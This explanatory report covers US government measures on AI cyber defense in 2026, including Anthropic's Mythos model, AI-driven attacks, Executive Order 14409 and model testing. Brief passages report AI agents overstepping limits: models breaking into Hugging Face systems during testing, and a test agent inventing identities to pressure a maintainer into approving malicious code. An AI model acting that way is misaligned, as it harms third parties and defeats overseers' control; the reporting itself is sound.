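# AI cyber defense measures considered by the US administration in August 2026

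## How AI changed hacking, and who defends US networks

In August 2026 the US administration said it was considering measures to defend computer networks with artificial intelligence (AI). Hacking was changing fast because AI models had become good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks, and some attackers were already using AI tools. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code for flaws and to notice intruders sooner. The government's measures include a clearinghouse for software flaws, wider access to AI tools for defenders, and plans for private companies to take part in cyber operations. Some of these measures were in place by August, while others were only under discussion.

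### From a flaw to an attack, or to a repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage. Large programs nearly always contain some, and many go unnoticed for years. If the software's developers don't know about a flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it.

After finding a flaw, an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, for example to run the attacker's commands. One flaw rarely gives full control of a machine, so attackers often chain several together. One might let them in as an ordinary user, and another might give them an administrator's powers. During the intrusion itself, the attacker uses the exploit against a real network, moves from machine to machine, and copies data or shuts systems down. Attackers can also break in without finding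 a flaw or writing an exploit if they have a stolen password or find a server that someone left open to the internet by mistake.

To get a flaw fixed, whoever finds it reports it to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers check the report, write a patch (a change that removes the flaw) and release it. Every organization that runs the software then has to install the patch, and its machines stay exposed until it does. This can take a long time because a hospital or power company, for example, may have to test the patch and plan a shutdown first. Some old systems no longer get patches. Attackers can also compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

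AI helps both attackers and defenders find bugs faster. It also helps attackers build exploits. Automated tools have found bugs for decades, but building exploits held attackers back, Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026). AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, can now run parts of the intrusion too. For defenders, models can check reports, draft patches and monitor network traffic. They help much less with installing patches, which depends on staff time and how long a service can be offline.

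### Mythos and the alarm of April 2026

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos chained several flaws together to go from ordinary user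 access to complete control. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before the announcement.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that their main concern, more than the discoveries themselves, was that Mythos could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and then join such blocks into a complete attack. A company has an interest in making its own product sound powerful, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reached a similar view after running its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over earlier frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in a field that was already improving fast.

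Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of defenders because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the most important software fixed first. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use of the model. On June 2, it began extending access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

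The government reacted on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure that the banks knew what Mythos and later models like it might do and were preparing for it. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to a bank. In one test, though, its team had broken into a web browser in a way that let a hacker's website read data from another site, and gave the victim's bank as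 an example.

Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out." In its announcement, Anthropic gave a different reason, saying it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also said it was in discussions with US officials and ready to help governments assess and reduce the risks, but it mentioned no agreement to hold the model back. It is unclear from the public record how much of the decision was the company's own.

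Bessent later told Fox News that the meeting had been "less dramatic" than it seemed. But within a week of the meeting he was calling Mythos a "step function change in abilities," the Miami Herald reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

### What attackers have done with AI

The April alarm was about what a model could do in tests, and official warnings through the summer were mostly forecasts. On June 22, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defense, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that the agency heads expected advanced hacking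 abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. The agencies also wrote that adversaries were already using AI to work faster, but gave no cases or figures. They recommended installing patches sooner, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who can log in, and acknowledged that most of this advice was old.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen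 exploitation grow along with the number of flaws that companies were finding.

Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) did report a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers used software packages that let AI agents carry out an attack. Developers had built these packages for red teaming, in which specialists attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weak spots. Criminals run them cheaply, either on open-weight models, which anyone can download, or through illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The agents work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly and learn at once from a failed attempt. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the agents exploited, and it said that good security practice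 would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

Experts had not seen exploitation rise in early November, although AI-assisted attacks had reportedly been climbing since September. The two statements probably concern different things. Horne's agency was comparing exploitation with the large number of newly found software flaws, while the later post was about agents that hunt for old mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. Incident reports also take time to accumulate, so an early rise may not have been visible yet.

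The FBI described the same pattern on December 5 in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the wording to an executive order.) The bureau said that since at least October, attackers had used AI in campaigns against organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement, in several sectors of critical infrastructure, the services a country depends on. Some attackers used ARTEX, a package for automated break-in tests that was also drawing the most attention in Britain. In the attacks the FBI described, the AI exploits several small configuration errors one after another until it has an administrator's control, using any passwords or keys it finds along the way. Because this happens so fast,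 the bureau advised organizations to let their systems automatically cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines, and to have people review the action afterward.

The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count of attacks. Skinner reported that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The targets were federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. So there is good evidence that these attacks are happening in the United States, but very little public evidence of how many there are or how much harm they do.

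The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at individual cases. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, it described two incidents from industry reports:

- In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity.
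- In June 2026 investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory for malicious software. Several AI agents read security research for new techniques, tried them against different security products in test environments and reported which worked.

In the February case, AI made up for a lack of skill. The June case involved preparation, and GAO's summary does not link it to any break-in. Overall, GAO found that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks, for instance by making fake messages more convincing, and that agents running several stages of an attack on their own are an emerging trend.

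These attacks differ from the ones that worried the Treasury in April. Mythos raised the prospect of attackers with a large supply of unknown software flaws and an exploit for each. The attacks that officials have described in public since then have mostly relied on weak passwords, exposed keys and badly configured systems. Patches stop few such attacks, so a program that finds and repairs software flaws mainly addresses a danger that, on the public evidence, has not yet arrived. It may arrive soon. On December 1, Britain's NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the abilities of the newest models.

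Defenders also have AI tools, and have used some kinds for decades. GAO found that newer generative models help them search source code for flaws and sift large amounts of network data quickly. The experts it consulted listed obstacles including cost, a shortage of staff with AI skills, and the new openings that AI tools give attackers. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative model is at attack or defense, so it is hard for buyers to compare products. One of GAO's 16 policy options is to require a person to authorize any consequential action by an AI tool. That is hard to reconcile with the FBI's advice to automate containment. Automation is riskier for defenders because an agent that wrongly shuts down a system can cause the damage an attacker wanted, while an attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC,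 argued in September that autonomous defense was not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI would favor attackers for the time being.

### The agencies and the March 2026 strategy

No single agency defends US networks, and private companies own much of the critical infrastructure. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Sean Cairncross leads, is the White House office for cyber policy. It coordinates other agencies but does not run their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. It can issue a Binding Operational Directive that orders civilian agencies to fix a vulnerability by a deadline. These directives don't bind private companies, which mostly get warnings and voluntary help. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense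 Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and secures national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. The Treasury works with banks and other financial firms on their sector's cybersecurity, which is why Bessent called the bankers in.

The administration already wanted more AI in cyber defense when only a small circle of people knew of Mythos. In February, ONCD official Alexandra Seymour promised rapid adoption of AI tools that "detect, divert and deceive" attackers, according to CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026). She added that the tools must not give attackers more to target. On March 6, the White House released its seven-page national cyber strategy, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).

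The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) has six pillars, and AI comes up in several. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), the main AI commitment is in the third pillar, on federal networks, where the administration wants to speed up the use of AI-enabled security tools. The fourth pillar includes data centers in the infrastructure to protect, and the fifth treats AI as a technology in which the country must stay ahead. CPO Magazine also noted that the strategy calls for rapid adoption of AI agents in cyber defense. The strategy promises incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks."

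It was unclear how any of this would happen. Cairncross had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy, but five days after the release, the Congressional Research Service found no sign of one. It also pointed out that the administration had rescinded some of the Biden administration's efforts toward the same goals. The administration had also cut staff at the major cyber agencies, and EDUCAUSE, in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, observed that the administration had offered no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its limited capacity.

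On March 11 the White House budget office, OMB, met with federal security chiefs and technology companies to discuss AI for cyber defense. According to OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026), some agencies already used AI, mostly inside commercial products. Participants said that uneven basic security was limiting these tools, including incomplete knowledge of which devices an agency has and weak control over who can log in. They wanted faster purchasing and approval of new software, and wanted human operators to stay in charge.

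Mythos appeared four weeks later. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security on June 2, the White House argued in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that growing AI capabilities required the government and private companies to act together.

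## What the administration said in August 2026

Administration officials talked about AI in cyber defense several times in August 2026, mostly in Las Vegas in the first week of the month. They wanted defenders to get AI tools quickly and companies to work closely with the government, and the most senior of them argued against regulation. No official appears to have said explicitly that the administration was considering AI measures for cyber defense, or to have listed any. In the remarks that the press reported, officials proposed no new program and gave no budget, lead agency or start date.

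### The remarks in Las Vegas

Cairncross spoke with Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection AI, on Tuesday, August 4, at Black Hat, a large security conference. Much of what he said defended the June executive order. He said the order tried to balance responsible use, security and mutual benefit without becoming regulation, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

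Cairncross said the government wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible," though he acknowledged that this raised security concerns. Every new user adds some risk of misuse. He returned to the problem at another conference on September 10, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time" for their systems to become more secure (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He argued that the lead mattered so much because progress was exponential and anyone who fell behind would struggle to catch up.

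Cairncross argued against managing this through regulation, which he said would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved. He wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and industry share information. He said agencies and companies should be connected before a breach happens, so that when one does, they can work out a remedy together and the structure can change to suit the problem. He contrasted this with the government's usual practice of writing "in a vacuum."

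He said the administration was carrying out the order with industry, but gave few other details of how the structure would work. The next day, Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, gave the example of Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. He expected it to bring together reports of flaws that people find with AI, on a scale that the government's older systems had never had to handle.

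Cairncross also wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. On the same day, the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its new voluntary testing program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Open models suit defenders with little money and organizations that don't want to send sensitive data to an outside provider. But nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, and Britain's NCSC later found criminals running attack agents on open-weight models. The administration's plan also depends on defenders getting the best tools first, while an open release gives everyone the same model on the same day. In the reported remarks, Cairncross did not explain how to reconcile that plan with his support for open models.

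On an August 5 panel, Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, argued that the government and private companies had always been reactive about network security and had to change. "We likely won't have time to pick up the pieces," he said, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026). Bloomberg had just reported a wave of sophisticated attacks on Wall Street firms. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, warned of a "multiyear phase where everyone is vulnerable," though he expected conditions to be closer to normal after a couple of years. He also wanted more than a select few to have access to AI's abilities.

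Duffy's remarks are slightly at odds with those of Cairncross. Much of the structure Cairncross described comes into use after something has gone wrong, whereas Duffy wanted policy that doesn't wait for a major incident. The two aims are compatible if defenders get their tools early and use them. That requires money and staff at the organizations that run the vulnerable systems, and the officials offered neither.

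### The companies' letter

On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to improve cyber defense. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed, as did Visa, Mastercard and Capital One. The signers argued that AI gives defenders new ways to find and fix flaws that have piled up over years, but that little time remains in this "defenders' window" before attacks using AI become more common and complex.

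Most of the weaknesses they listed were familiar: unpatched software, badly configured systems, weak logins, and users with more permissions than they need. They asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and raise its standards for the technology it buys or builds, including AI-generated code. They said security companies should test their defenses against frontier models and make AI-powered defense available to operators of critical infrastructure. They also said AI companies should provide model access, funding, and training, and make sure that AI systems acting on their own remain traceable and accountable.

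The signers wanted governments to coordinate across borders, fund essential services that lack staff or budget, and impose penalties or other consequences on attackers. The requests Otto lists do not include new rules for AI companies. The signers and Cairncross seem to agree on that point, but such rules would apply to several of the signers. Many signers also sell the tools whose wider use they recommend. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that AI was bringing "a generational shift in cybersecurity." The firm's executives based their concern on internal tests of frontier models and on attacks that used commercial AI tools. The firm sells protection against such attacks.

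Still, the signers' diagnosis has proved fairly accurate, since the attacks that the NCSC and the FBI described in the fall mostly relied on weaknesses the companies had listed. The signers also asked for funding and hands-on support for organizations such as small water utilities, while in August the administration was mainly offering access and coordination. A small utility may have nobody who can run an AI tool or deal with the hundreds of flaws it finds, in which case better information sharing does little to help.

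### Flexible coordination or binding rules

On the day Cairncross spoke at Black Hat, five Democratic senators released a letter attacking the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to AI, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the effort. Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff also signed, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The copy from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) is dated August 3 and addressed to six recipients, including Bessent and Cairncross.

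Much of the senators' complaint about "ad hoc" policy was that the government interfered unpredictably, not simply that it did too little. They asked the White House for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models," according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). In a statement from her office, Senator Gillibrand demanded clear rules in place of "constantly changing dictates from the White House." The senators feared that uncertainty would push customers toward Chinese open-weight models. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to Senate Democrats, this was already happening. Their claim is hard to establish because customers might also choose the Chinese models for their lower price.

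The senators wanted Congress to write the process for evaluating frontier models into law. MeriTalk quoted their request for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" and reported that they wanted an answer within 30 days. They also said the government should not be passive, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during testing.

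Cairncross and the senators both claimed to be protecting American competitiveness. Cairncross thought rules would slow companies down, while the senators thought the lack of clear rules was driving customers away.

Cairncross's 48 hours were an exaggeration, but a rule that named dangerous models or set a fixed test score as its threshold could indeed be out of date within months. Mythos seemed exceptional in April, but by August developers were regularly releasing models with similar abilities, according to Nextgov/FCW. Other rules depend much less on what the newest model can do. In July a bipartisan group of six House members proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also described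 a bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Auditors would have to update their tests constantly, but the audit requirement itself could stay the same. CISA's directives to civilian agencies already work in a similar way, since the deadline applies regardless of how the flaw was found.

Cairncross's own description of the problem further weakens his argument. In September he said that AI had not created new problems in finding flaws and writing code, but had "dragged to the surface" ones that had existed for decades. He blamed the lack of resources and attention given to basic security. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI said at the same conference that the solutions weren't new either. If they are right, a rule requiring basic protections could stay useful for years. Cairncross may have been thinking only of rules about AI models, and those models do change fast. In that case, his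 objection to regulation doesn't help decide how to get a power company or a hospital to secure its network.

A voluntary arrangement also leaves open what happens when a company and the government disagree. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but would risk legal and financial trouble. It also noted that the government had suddenly locked down access to Anthropic's models over vaguely specified security concerns, which suggested that officials might not wait for their own testing process to finish. This flexibility makes it harder for companies to plan products.

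On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressured the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Few rule-writers would have anticipated that case, which is an argument for a structure that can adapt. But it also shows why lawmakers were reluctant to leave safety testing to the companies' goodwill.

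By August, it was harder to accuse the administration of improvising than it had been in early summer. In July, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" over how the White House vetted models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). By August 4 the administration had a finished framework for voluntary testing, and officials met that day with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss it. But SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, judged that the process had become more formal but remained a "black box." That seems right, since the companies at the meeting had a procedure to follow that their customers, their smaller competitors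 and most of the public could not see.

An opinion column in Semafor offered a more charitable explanation for the secrecy, arguing that the government did not really have any methods to hide yet and comparing the situation to the early days of aviation. This explanation counters the suspicion of concealment, but it supports much of what the senators said about improvisation. It also became less convincing over time. A coalition asked the president to publish the framework on September 9, in a letter posted by the policy group ARI (2026), and Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, found it still secret in October. ONCD later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

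The senators' position also had a weakness, because they were asking for a law and Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI safety law despite years of trying. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that on August 24 one House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee to take up the act in September, with new language on containing AI models. In the short run, the alternative to voluntary coordination was probably no coordination. That is a decent argument for starting with Cairncross's structure, but it does little to justify stopping there. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, called for the executive branch to work with companies on finding and patching flaws, and for Congress to act too, possibly by imposing requirements.

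The administration kept the same course in the fall. On September 29 it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reported that Cairncross warned against overregulation again two days later. By November a Republican, Senator Mike Rounds, had joined the critics. He and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote that the country's defenses "are not keeping pace" and asked for a national effort against AI-enabled threats, citing slow patching as one reason (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). About a week later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to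 Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described the administration's work as a coordinated effort by the whole government.

### Considered, ordered or running

The administration was considering a few measures. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials discussed in June having CISA use Mythos to scan federal agencies' networks for unknown flaws. At the end of August, the Pentagon was preparing a cyber strategy that emphasized offensive operations, AI adoption and closer ties with industry. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on September 2 that the strategy was nearly ready. The White House was also weighing a government-led incubator to invest in cybersecurity research and create startups. The table below omits the incubator because it became public only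 on September 17, in *White House Weighs US Incubator for Cyber Research, Startups* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Other measures were further along. The June order directed agencies to strengthen the defenses of military, intelligence and civilian networks, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Will Trump's cyber-security plan allow private companies to 'hack back'?* that the president issued a memorandum in August on using "vetted companies" against hackers. Gold Eagle had been operating since July, when the White House (2026) announced its launch. The status of the testing program is less clear. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the program, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA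 wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| CISA scans of federal networks with Mythos | Considered | In discussion in June; the officials in Las Vegas reported no decision |
| Support for American open-source AI | Considered | Cairncross was "looking at ways" to promote it |
| Pentagon cyber strategy with a larger role for AI | Considered | In preparation |
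| Stronger defenses for government networks | Ordered | Executive Order 14409, June 2 |
| Work with vetted companies against hackers | Ordered | Presidential memorandum, August |
| Voluntary testing of frontier models | Ordered | Framework finished by August 4; contents and participants secret |
| Gold Eagle | Running | Launched in July |
| AI tools in federal agencies | Running in some agencies | Some already in use in March, according to OMB; agencies had since begun testing and deploying newer models |

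## The June executive order and the testing of AI models

Most of what officials defended in Las Vegas comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order gives agencies cyber defense duties and sets up a voluntary program in which the government tests AI models for hacking ability before developers release them.

The testing program departed from the administration's earlier policy. Trump began his term by telling officials to undo the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). A July 2025 action plan then called for a hands-off policy so that American companies could stay ahead of China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some tasks in the new order resemble ones in the 2023 Biden order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.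 The new order is mostly about cyberattacks, while the Biden order also dealt with AI safety, such as whether a model's behavior fits human values.

### The drafting

In early May, ONCD was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cited a person familiar with the plan who said work on it had started before Mythos. The New York Times had reported a broader idea, an executive order that could have several agencies test new models. Economic and technology advisers worried about anything that might complicate the use of AI, while national security officials worried about a major attack.

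Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by May 8 the draft order did not require companies to get government approval for their models. The draft would have brought AI companies into existing programs for sharing information about cyber threats. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a plan for voluntary testing in which the NSA might run classified tests.

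*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent worried Cairncross was not moving fast enough to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two men disagreed over who was responsible for what. Its sources were anonymous officials and others familiar with the dispute. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Bessent's interest came partly from banks' warnings that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems to attack. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of that volume. The signed order put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for software flaws.

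Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called it off a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, reportedly led the opposition, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

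The rejected draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with anyone else. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30, as the lobbying firm BGR noted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The only other notable difference BGR found was that the commerce secretary now had to be among the officials consulted.

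The government gave up two-thirds of its testing time after industry objected. The signed order also omits the Pentagon-led tests, but the press accounts do not explain why. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases. But the agencies now have a lot to do in a month. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a problem is or how to fix it, and that even an agreed fix takes time to roll out.

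### Duties and deadlines

The order gives agencies 30 days for most of its cyber defense duties and 60 days for the testing program. The table follows the order's text on the White House website and includes due dates that the Congressional Research Service calculated.

| Duty | Who carries it | Due | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the defense of national security systems a priority | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Hard to check, since the order names no product |
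| Do the same for the Defense Department's systems | Defense Department | July 2 | Hard to check, for the same reason |
| Issue Binding Operational Directives and guidance for civilian agencies; expand AI-enabled defensive tools and access to them | CISA | July 2 | Not clear |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with ONCD, the NSA and CISA | July 2 | White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14 |
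| Determine whether grant programs have money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | July 2 | Not clear |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Not clear |
| Develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Not clear |
| Design a voluntary framework for testing models before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Met, according to the White House |
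| Give priority to prosecuting crimes committed with AI | Attorney General | None | Ongoing |

The Congressional Research Service published its overview on July 9, a week after the first deadlines, and did not say which agencies had met them. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the testing framework the final action the order required. That would mean the other actions were complete, but the think tank offered no evidence on the CISA directives, the grant review or the hiring.

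Even complete answers would reveal little about the first two duties. The order directs the officials in charge of military and intelligence systems to take "appropriate and expeditious action" but sets no standard for it. CISA's duty is more concrete because the agency has to publish something. But CISA can only offer tools and advice to the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order mentions.

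The clearinghouse appears to have been late. The Treasury had until July 2 to form it, and the public announcement came on July 14, though the agencies may have set it up earlier and waited to announce it. In late June, Mueller reported that the administration's talks with Anthropic over export controls could delay the order's implementation.

The order provides no new money for these duties and makes everything in it subject to the funds Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It was also unclear who would pay for more cybersecurity services for states and local authorities. The grant clause only calls for a check on whether existing programs have relevant money to spare. That money would go to applicants who develop AI for detecting flaws, so organizations that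 struggle to install patches would gain little from it.

The hiring clause does not specify a number of posts. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had already cut CISA's staff by a third, and the latest White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency. The center also doubted that the Treasury, which knows the banking system well, had the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government.

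The clause on crime asks the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, computer break-ins and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a system. It specifically mentions the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully, but it creates no new offenses.

### From the classified test to the release

The testing program starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how good a model is at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop it and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The order contains no public definition of the term.

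Both the benchmark and the threshold are classified. Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company may never learn how its model scored. There are decent reasons for the secrecy, since a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA worries about most. But developers also have no obvious way to challenge a mistake. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a policy group, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no duties to the label, so the harm he fears would have to come indirectly, for example from nervous customers or another agency that acts on the label.

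The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal acknowledges that another assessor would take time, which is awkward when the review lasts at most a month. The delay would be small if the centers checked the benchmark in advance and left individual models to the NSA.

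A developer that wants to take part can first ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to count as covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it. The order does not say that access means handing over the model's parameters. According to DiMolfetta, "access" might mean that the NSA uses the model through a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives access for security tests of classified networks. The arrangement matters to the developer because a copy on a government system is one more copy that a spy could steal.

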